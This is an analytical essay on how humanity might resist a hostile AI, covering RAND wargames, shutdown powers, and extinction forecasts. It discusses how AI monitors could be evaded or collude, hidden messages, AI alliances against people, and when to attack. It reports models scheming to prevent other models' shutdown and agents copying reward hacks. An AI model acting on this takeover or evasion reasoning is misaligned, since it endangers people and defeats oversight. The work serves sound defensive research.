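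The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear weapons in space to create pulses that damage electronics on the ground, in the hope of destroying or crippling the hardware the AI runs on. The same pulses could disable power, communications and computers, perhaps so badly that people could no longer fight the AI or look after themselves.

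Vermeer doubts that this would be a viable option. Nobody can predict how much real equipment a pulse would damage, and he thinks the only way to find out would be to set one off. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. These would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate with their own weapons. Even if they didn't, the pulse would be worthwhile only if it damaged the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than people's ability to survive.

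Shutting down the global internet could stop the AI from making more copies of itself and prevent existing copies from working together. But finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and much other infrastructure depend on the internet. Without preparation, a shutdown would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being. The extent of the harm would depend on which services failed and for how long.

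The internet has few central points from which anyone could turn it off. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic, but numerous organisations run them, many outside the United States. He also considers physically disconnecting the equipment, which would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. He thinks disconnecting all of it in time would be physically impossible. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it was on, and organise that work without the internet.

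The third measure is to send specialised AI against the hostile one. Vermeer describes two types. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the hostile AI and delete it. Either would probably do less damage to human infrastructure than a pulse or a shutdown, but it could have unintended effects or become a second AI that people could not control.

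These tools are only ideas, so nobody knows whether they would work. A hunter/killer AI would need to be independent enough to compete with its target yet remain under human control, and Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to achieve both. One important advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centres, whereas the hostile AI might have to take computing power wherever it could find it. He considers this approach more likely to work than the other two.

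Vermeer suggests that the measures might work better in combination. Governments could first use specialised AI to remove the hostile one, then restrict the internet to stop it from spreading again, and keep the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. He warns that even this might not be enough.

His conclusions are discouraging, but they assume a particularly bad situation, in which the AI is already spreading worldwide and can survive without people to maintain it. A newly hostile AI that still needed human workers to keep its power on would be easier to resist. He also leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter the AI or persuade it to stop. He thinks such measures would probably be better than a pulse where people can identify specific targets.

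Vermeer thinks that if governments had planned together beforehand, many of them could act quickly and locally instead of relying on one country to do something drastic. That seems right. A week's notice could be very useful if governments had agreed years earlier on who would disconnect what, but it would be of little use if they still had to negotiate this.

### Finding out who is attacking

People could know that they were under attack without knowing that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency that explored this problem. RAND ran it four times, with different players, over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 places in the four groups, 17 went to current or former US government officials and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, while another had only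 one among its twelve players.

The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the American president. Each exercise lasted two hours and had two parts. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind the attack. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

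The players recommended very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted to respond forcefully and to prevent China from making a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

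The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess about who was attacking could therefore waste a week and even start a war between the two countries whose cooperation the players thought most important, leaving both with fewer resources to use against the AI. An AI that attacked openly but concealed its identity would keep part of the advantage of surprise, but it could not make threats or offer terms in its own name until it revealed itself.

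Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, so governments could begin them at once, while investigators were still identifying the attacker. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players thought existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be almost impossible once a rogue AI had spread so widely. They wanted a way to analyse AI systems quickly and trace their origin, which would probably require help from AI companies. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for infrastructure, and a detailed plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. All four groups wanted a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any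 crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some players feared people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes players who also lost time, because they had no agreed test for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They debated what they were facing when they could have been responding to it, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. There may be no clear signal, however, because the Institute for Security and Technology, in a *Q&A* from February 2026, expects people to lose control of an AI gradually and then suddenly, without obvious alarms.

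### What an exercise with human players can show

RAND's researchers wrote the Robot Insurgency scenario beforehand, so its AI could not respond to the players or do anything that the researchers had not imagined. The exercise therefore can't show how a superintelligence would fight or how likely it would be to win. The players' pessimism is not independent evidence either, because they were responding to a scenario in which the AI agents had already spread around the world.

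The exercise is more informative about how people would respond. Participants with government experience could not agree on a response until they knew who was attacking, and they didn't know which systems to disconnect or whether the government could disconnect them. These problems would arise even with a much less intelligent attacker, and a more intelligent one could try to make them worse.

Even on that side, the results are only suggestive. A real government would have intelligence agencies and thousands of staff, whereas the players had two hours and no preparation. But real officials would be frightened and tired, and might not be able to trust their phones. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to explore a problem that people don't yet understand well. They plan to repeat the exercises with some of the missing preparations in place, such as a way for players to trace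 the attack quickly. That would still not predict who would win, but it could help governments decide what to prepare first.

### What governments have ready

Official preparation for such an attack was still at an early stage at the end of 2026. In October the British government announced that its cyber security agency and its AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) acknowledges that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that Britain will need new expertise and capabilities to respond. The government had also used AI in two pilot projects to find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in its own systems, and planned to extend the programme.

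Britain's main legislation on the subject is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A minister told a parliamentary committee in February that part 4 of the bill would give the government new powers to issue directions on national security grounds (Hansard, third sitting, 2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would go further, allowing ministers to acquire "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the amendment, has published it. Computer Weekly reports that the proposal is meant for cases where an AI poses a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

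Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords were still asking for emergency powers of this kind in September. The government proposed its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. This could make a second attack less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't give the government the power to stop the first one.

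A British power to shut down data centres would also not stop copies running abroad. Britain's ordinary cyber defences are weak too. In *Cyber chief*, a statement from November 2026, the country's National Cyber Security Centre says that it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed.

The United States had a general plan but no dedicated shutdown law. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in a November 2025 report that the government's AI Action Plan was an ambitious foundation but left unclear how officials would carry it out and what authority they would have. In a single week a year later, California and members of Congress put forward three proposals for emergency shutdown powers. None had become law by 23 November 2026, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers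 Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The article criticises the proposals for assuming that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe, without defining what evidence should count or requiring proof that the shutdown procedure works.

Colgan and colleagues make the related criticism that American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it. A law settling who is in charge could save hours of argument, but that person would still need to know which buildings to shut down and how to get past their backup power.

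China's government officially recognises that AI incidents could cause a catastrophe, as natural disasters, cyberattacks and epidemics could. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that Chinese rules require developers to assess systems before release and to report incidents, but that emergency preparation is still underdeveloped. It recommends requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect once an AI has certain dangerous abilities. These steps would mainly help prevent and detect a disaster, and would do less to help people fight one.

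Much of RAND's work in 2026 also deals with what to do beforehand. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts on which laws and policies would most reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, including one caused by loss of control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the United States more resilient and keeping its options open, whatever course AI development takes. The nine strategies RAND published in April are for stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

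Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. He proposes a framework for containing the AI, neutralising the threat and making infrastructure and institutions better able to survive. Governments may have secret plans that go further. But many of the measures the RAND players wanted would need companies, foreign governments and the public to cooperate, and a plan those groups had never seen would be hard to carry out in a week.

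## Whether other AI systems would defend people

Some AI systems might fight for people if many strong ones exist when the attack begins, though the scenario usually sets one AI against all of humanity. Vermeer examined three emergency measures and thought specialised AI was the most likely to work. The defending AIs would have to be strong enough to affect the outcome and stay on people's side. Misjudging their loyalty would be more dangerous the stronger they were.

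### Whether only a superintelligence could stop one

Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* separates what an AI wants from what it can do. If no option open to an AI has a real chance of leading to takeover, people are safe from takeover even if the AI is thoroughly hostile. People could try to reach that position by limiting the AI's abilities or by changing its surroundings. Better laboratory security might keep it from copying itself out, and better cyber defences and a prepared international response would leave it less to exploit in the wider world. Limiting its abilities can only go so far, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at almost everything.

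Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is that the AI could use plans that people would never have thought of and might not recognise even while it was carrying them out. An open attack makes recognition somewhat easier, because people know that the AI is hostile, but they still might not know which of its many actions mattered.

Monitors might also be unable to check enough of an AI's actions. Suppose they examine one in every thousand at random and always recognise a bad one. If the AI needs only five bad actions to escape, it has a 99.5% chance of completing them unexamined (0.999^5). If it needs a thousand, the chance is about 37%. AI monitors could check far more actions than human ones, and Carlsmith thinks that with enough computing power they could be fast and thorough. But the extra checking helps only if they can recognise a superhuman AI's plan.

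These difficulties lead to the hypothesis that only a superintelligent AI could stop another. If it is true, people are in an awkward position, because AIs able to defeat the attacker could also take over themselves if they joined forces with it. The hypothesis could be false in several ways:

- Slightly weaker AIs that people could trust might win because they had more computing power and knew the ground better.
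- Narrow systems, such as a program that only looks for security flaws, might provide superhuman skill without having long-term goals of their own.
- AIs might help to build defences that people could check for themselves, such as software with a mathematical proof that it works as intended.
- Defending might be much easier than attacking in some areas, as it is with a one-time pad.

Outnumbering a superhuman attacker may not be enough for defending AIs to win. A commenter on Carlsmith's *How might we solve the alignment problem* points out that enough four-year-olds can lift anything that one five-year-old can, but that some group of five-year-olds could lift a weight that no number of four-year-olds could. Likewise, many weaker AIs might defeat a single superintelligence but lose to a million copies of it. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on whether the defenders could keep the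 attacker from getting large amounts of hardware.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about oversight if people can get superhuman help from AIs they have good reason to trust, but he calls relying on AIs that might be working against them "extremely dicey". People could test an AI monitor by slipping fake attack plans into the real work to see whether it reports them. They could also restrict the channels between the monitor and the AI it watches, or reword messages to remove hidden meanings. Monitors are in some ways easier to test than attackers. A hostile AI can behave well until it gets a good opportunity, but a monitor that is secretly helping it has to let the real attack through, so it must avoid reporting anything that might be that attack. But a superintelligent monitor might be able to tell fake plans from real ones.

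For these reasons, his hopes rest mostly on AIs that are not yet superintelligent. People could use them to strengthen their defences before a superintelligence existed, but a very fast rise in AI's abilities would not leave enough time to do this.

### Many AIs instead of one

*The polarity problem*, a paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, argues that several would probably be safer because people would be less likely to lose power. An attacker's prospects depend on how it compares with everyone who can resist it, including other AIs. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, makes this point and worries mainly about abilities becoming concentrated in a few hands. An AI that could easily outwit everyone alive today might be no more capable than other AIs of its time.

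A lone attacker could then face billions of capable agents that watch networks, repair software and search for its copies without sleeping. Defenders would also be less likely to face weapons they couldn't understand, the problem illustrated by the cavalry of 1825, because AIs with scientific ability similar to the attacker's could discover the same weapons or at least understand them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has developed a related idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, in which loyal AIs as able as the attacker could copy whatever worked for it. The side with more resources should therefore win, and people would start with nearly all the resources.

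The defenders, however, would have to keep billions of people supplied with food, clean air and electricity, while the attacker could ignore those needs. People might also slow their own AIs by insisting on approving each decision. If they let the AIs act without approval, they would be relying entirely on having made the AIs loyal.

Counting agents can also exaggerate the number of independent defenders. Most of the billions of agents might be copies of a few companies' models, and copies are likely to share the same flaws. If one company were far ahead, every other AI might be too weak to help. *Could a company overpower nations* describes a scenario in which Anthropic is in that position and people are "forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

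Some AIs might help people without caring about them. If one AI were close to taking over, every AI with different goals would have a reason to stop it, since the winner would probably disable them too. People might survive for some time because hostile AIs kept stopping one another from taking over. But once the leading AI was defeated, the others would have no reason to keep helping people, and one of them might try to take over next.

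Competition between the companies and governments that own AIs could also make an attack easier. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes enormous pressure to be the first to build an economy of robots run by superintelligence, because of the military and economic advantages. Under that pressure, each owner could give its AI the factories and machines that a newly hostile AI would otherwise lack.

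### Alliances against people

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes starts from the premise that the AIs coordinate against humanity. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* tries to explain why they would, even if they had nothing in common and no loyalty to one another. It first gives three ways in which superintelligences might cooperate while people were watching:

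- Good reasoners might come to think so similarly that each could predict the others and keep to a bargain that none of them had ever discussed.
- Each might be able to verify what the others wanted. They could then agree to build a new AI that served all their goals in agreed proportions.
- They might hide messages in ordinary text or computer code that people could not detect.

The essay then argues that the AIs don't need any of these abilities. Its example is a tribe that offers to help one colonial power against another. The two powers hate each other, but they share a history and meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Before their next meeting with the tribe, they discover the offer, use it as a bargaining chip and reach a better deal at the tribe's expense. AIs that could negotiate with one another much faster than with people might do the same.

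This is a good reason not to build a defence on AIs' dislike of each other. But the colonial powers could eventually seize almost everything the tribe had, whereas people would own the hardware that the AIs run on from the start. People can also examine and retrain their AIs, and the tribe could do neither to the colonial powers. One company's AI would not automatically be able to inspect another's, so the AIs might have trouble verifying each other's promises. The idea that good reasoners would cooperate without communicating is even more speculative.

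A commenter on the essay expects two coalitions. AIs that care about people to some extent would naturally unite around people's interests, and the thoroughly misaligned ones would unite only in response, much as the Axis powers did against the Allies. This is plausible if developers give most AIs at least some concern for people. The outcome would then depend on which coalition was stronger. The comparison with the Second World War is only partly reassuring, because although the Allies won, much of eastern Europe passed from one occupier to another.

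A little evidence suggests that AIs may side with one another without making a deal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models acted to stop other models from being shut down, although their instructions never mentioned doing so.

Even AIs that never formed an alliance could do people great harm by fighting each other. They would fight over power stations, factories and data centres, many of which are in or near cities. If the attacker lost to an AI that was indifferent to people, humanity would be little better off than if the attacker had won.

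### Attacking before rivals catch up

Rival AIs could also affect when an AI attacks. An AI whose goals nobody shares has to defeat people and then every other AI with different goals. Waiting makes it stronger but gives more rivals time to appear.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of beating humanity today and no rivals. Both its chance and the number of AIs grow every year. If humanity loses, each AI is equally likely to win the fight that follows, so the first AI's chance of ending up in charge is its chance of beating humanity divided by the number of AIs. The table compares an AI whose chance of beating humanity grows faster than the number of AIs with one whose chance grows more slowly.

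| Years the AI waits | Chance of beating humanity doubles yearly, number of AIs grows by half | Chance of beating humanity grows by half yearly, number of AIs doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 0.08% |

Under these assumptions, the faster-growing AI does best to wait about seven years, until it is certain to beat humanity, and then attack before more rivals arrive. The slower one does best to attack at once, even with a 1% chance of winning, because its chances only get worse.

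A series of feeble attacks could be very good for people if they learned from the failures. If a hundred independent attacks each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But if people fixed enough after each failure to halve the next attacker's chance, the overall risk would stay at about 2% however many AIs tried. If people learned the wrong lesson, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, the feeble attacks would be much more dangerous than they looked.

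The argument also assumes that the winner takes everything. As in the bargaining model of war, AIs could do better by agreeing to share the prize. An AI might value a guaranteed tenth of it about as much as a one-in-ten chance of all of it, and ten AIs that pooled their strength would be far more likely to beat humanity. They would also no longer have to hurry. Such a pact would be fragile if the first to betray the others gained a large advantage, or if a member could win people's trust by exposing the rest.

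An AI worried about rivals has choices besides attacking. It could try to slow them down by sabotaging their development, or by causing a limited disaster that frightened people into stopping AI research. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in weeks, it might face so few rivals that it had no need to hurry.

### What would keep a dominant AI from taking everything

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks how a misaligned superintelligence would treat people if it wanted only their resources. He begins with a world in which governments can punish it, then removes people's protections one at a time.

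| What people can still do | What restrains the AI | When the restraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Punishment would cost it more than trading | Punishing it costs people more than the theft did |
| Move their production to a rival AI's territory | It would lose future income | It is too impatient to care, or people can no longer leave |
| Nothing, but the AI can keep taking what they produce | Ruined people would produce less for it to take | It is too impatient to care |
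| Refuse to produce more than they need, when the AI has only one chance to take anything | There is nothing worth stealing, so it pays in advance for future goods | It is too impatient to wait for delivery, so it ignores them |

The second and third cases depend on the same calculation. Suppose that an AI can seize everything and get 100 now but only 20 in each later period, because people have fled or no longer have much reason to work. Or it can take a moderate share worth 50 in every period. The totals depend on its patience, measured as in Saklakov's model:

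- With a patience of 0.9, the moderate share is worth 500 in total and seizing everything is worth 280.
- With a patience of 0.5, the moderate share is worth 100 and seizing everything is worth 120.

With these numbers, the AI holds back if its patience is at least 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He also warns that giving AIs only short-term goals, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

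In Saklakov's model, by contrast, patience makes an AI more willing to fight to avoid being switched off. The two results are compatible because Thompson's AI is one that people can no longer punish and that benefits from keeping them productive. During an open attack, people can still harm the AI, so Saklakov's model probably describes its motives better until it has won.

Thompson's result also depends on the AI wanting what people produce. He argues that even an AI that was better than people at every job might leave some work to them because its computing power was more valuable elsewhere. His argument holds only if people produce more for the AI than it gives up by keeping them alive. People use land and energy, and an AI with enough robots might have better uses for both. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that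 people could pay it to do less damage. But they would need to own something the AI wanted and couldn't take.

In this model, rival AIs protect people only while people can move between them and the AIs do not collude. Even then, people could avoid the worst outcome and still lose control. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people and looks after them because healthy slaves produce more. That would still be a takeover by the usual definition.

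### How cheating spread among AI agents

Direct evidence on whether AIs influence one another's conduct is recent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them sessions of a single OpenAI model. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report that the task was impossible.

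Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

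Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Every network had one planted agent that always cheated, and none of the submissions carried a label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

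This is only weak evidence that AIs would conspire against people. An agent that copied a cheat was taking a shortcut that appeared to have approval, and the agents often cited that approval in their written reasoning. A copying agent did not have to share a goal with its teammates, keep a secret or harm anyone. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

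The models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If such differences carried over to more serious misconduct, a defence using several companies' models would be less likely to fail all at once than one using copies of a single model. The experiments still give defenders reason for caution, because an AI that behaves well when tested alone may behave badly after seeing what other AIs do.

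## Whether defeat would mean extinction

People could lose a war against an AI and survive. Arguments about AI often conflate three outcomes: people lose control, most people die, and everyone dies. Containment has failed once people lose control, even if nobody dies.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better methods of aligning it. He makes a weaker claim about deaths, saying that "most people could die" if that happens.

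Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate case. Someone who predicts it has to explain why nobody could interrupt the disaster and why no group could survive or adapt. Showing that an AI could wreck the world economy, or even kill billions, doesn't explain either.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, before his work on safeguards, Michael Vermeer published a RAND study with two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too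 numerous and too widely scattered. They tried to prove it wrong with three existing kinds of threat:

- **Nuclear war.** It would be cataclysmic, but some people would most likely survive.
- **Pandemics.** The researchers could not tell whether extinction was likely, but they could not rule it out.
- **Deliberate damage to the climate.** This could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

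Vermeer's team also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to make extinction its goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. The team thought extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but could not rule it out, and they found it plausible that someone might build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

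Attacking openly is a problem for an AI that needs to hide. Once people know they are under attack, they can isolate themselves, guard dangerous facilities and stop helping it. An AI that had finished its preparations in secret would avoid much of this problem.

RAND's case for survival rests largely on the size of the human population. Killing 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.9999%, and the last few people would probably be the hardest to reach.

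At a death rate of 99.99%, a city of a million people would have about a hundred survivors, and most villages would have none. The survivors would have no electricity, hospitals or supply of manufactured goods, and many might never find one another. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes a warning from Vermeer and his colleagues that a small surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". They also accept that a capable attacker might combine several threats, in which case assessing each one alone would understate the total danger.

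Past recoveries are also an imperfect guide. Human societies recovered from terrible plagues, but unlike a plague, a hostile AI that was still running could search for survivors. Their prospects would therefore depend on whether the disaster had also disabled the AI.

### Threats that nobody can describe

Critics of the RAND study object that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to dangers people already know about. They say Vermeer and his colleagues tried to predict the behaviour of something far cleverer than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with their example of a chess player.

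The trouble with this reply is that researchers can't estimate how likely an unknown threat is, how many people it would kill or what would stop it.

Both points seem right, and they limit what the study can establish. Its doubts about nuclear war are good evidence on that subject but poor evidence about a weapon based on science that people don't have. However, any weapon, known or unknown, would have to reach everyone to cause extinction, and that would be harder because people are scattered across the planet.

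The critics' other objection is stronger. Conquerors seldom kill all their opponents, because they only have to make resistance look hopeless. The critics give the example of Rotterdam, which German aircraft bombed in May 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that won control in a similar way could then kill people by any method and over any length of time, without having to hide.

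The Dutch had already been fighting a much stronger army for several days, so the bombing alone did not defeat them. They also had reason to think that most of them would survive occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to kill everyone would have little reason to surrender unless it persuaded them otherwise. Still, the objection shows that RAND's conditions apply only to a direct attempt at extinction, because an AI that took over first could later destroy humanity without ever having aimed to.

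### An AI that still needs people

An AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power stations, repair the grid and make the chips. In the pandemic scenario, RAND's researchers expected that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI with any long-term goal would therefore have a strong reason not to kill people too early.

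Cotra, who now works at the research organisation METR, turned this into a milestone in January 2026. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, and eventually to mine materials, make chips and build new data centres. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

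The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take far longer. In a discussion with Cotra in 2026, he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, and his median estimate was 50 years. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree mainly about the physical world:

- **Robots' bodies.** Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are nowhere near human hands in touch and control, or human bodies in durability. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is poor software, which better AI would fix.
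- **Growth.** Lee points to a simple delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still hasn't. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a good humanoid prototype and a hundred million or more cheap, reliable robots.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** If everyone in the chip industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.
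- **Other technology.** Cotra thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots by inventing something more like living organisms. Lee thinks that could itself take decades.

The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After twelve years they will have made about 41 million. Most of those will still be working if the robots last for years, but if each lasts only a week, fewer than 400,000 will be working at any time in the twelfth year.

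Lee's examples come from companies that had to make a profit and satisfy regulators. An AI that had already won would have to do neither, and it could force people to build what it needed. So his estimate probably overstates how long an AI would depend on people after a victory. It is more useful for judging the position of an AI that attacked in the next few years, when most of the robots it needed would not exist yet.

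Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to depend on people only briefly. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that people would only slow a superintelligence down, even in building a power plant. They note that a chess program now plays better alone than with a human partner. This example supports their view of what a superintelligence would eventually prefer, but because chess requires no physical work, it doesn't show how soon the AI could replace the people who keep its power on.

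Even a long period of dependence on human workers would protect only some people. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Forty million would be half a percent of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and suppliers, so the number an AI needed might be several times larger, but still a small part of humanity. This dependence is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt early extinction than to doubt billions of deaths.

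AIs' need for human workers doesn't rule out takeover either. Cotra thinks AIs could hold firm control of the world while people still did important physical jobs. She would like researchers to track how many workers the AIs need, because once the number fell to a few thousand, coerced people or willing helpers might be enough. An AI might also kill people while it still needed them, either because it overestimated its independence, in which case it would fail by its own standards, or because it could achieve its goal without surviving.

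### What an AI might do after winning

Once an AI no longer needed people, their survival would depend on its goals. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. He warns that the notes are quick and speculative, but they are useful for separating the reasons people might die.

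| Cause of death after or during a takeover | Greenblatt's guess at the chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| The AI's industry destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including steps to keep power | 5% |
| The AI actively wants people dead or changed beyond recognition | 4% |

Greenblatt's estimates imply an average death toll of about half of humanity. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that everyone dies, which contributes 25 percentage points. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 points.

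His largest number depends on how little an AI would give up by sparing people. An AI that turned the Earth's resources to its own use would kill everyone as a side effect if it didn't care about them at all. But Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and would take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. That preference might be left over from training. More speculatively, some other civilisation that cared about people might offer the AI something in exchange for sparing them.

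He puts the chance of at least a slight preference at about 85%. He allows a 20% chance that this preference wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, make a mistake or be competing with other AIs that gave people nothing. The chance that slight concern would save people from the AI's industry is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 68%. He lowers the risk a little further because the AI might care much more than slightly.

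A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts much of the reasoning but gives the AI no more than a 10% to 15% chance of caring even a little. If everyone dies when it doesn't care, as Greenblatt assumes, extinction becomes at least 85% likely after a takeover. So two people who agree about how a takeover would work can disagree widely about whether anyone would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares, at the pessimistic end, call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence would care about.

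Slight concern would protect people much less during the fighting. An AI might spare people if it gave up almost nothing by doing so, and still kill a great many if that improved its chances of winning. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, since they would find it harder to secure control any other way. An early open attack by a weak AI might therefore kill a great many people even if humanity won.

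### What the forecasts measure

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, exchanged arguments and estimated the probability of various disasters by 2100. The median AI specialist put extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. They also asked about an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the medians were 12% for the specialists and about 2% for the superforecasters. Both groups evidently thought that most such catastrophes would not end in extinction. Individual estimates for extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the most extreme 5% at each end.

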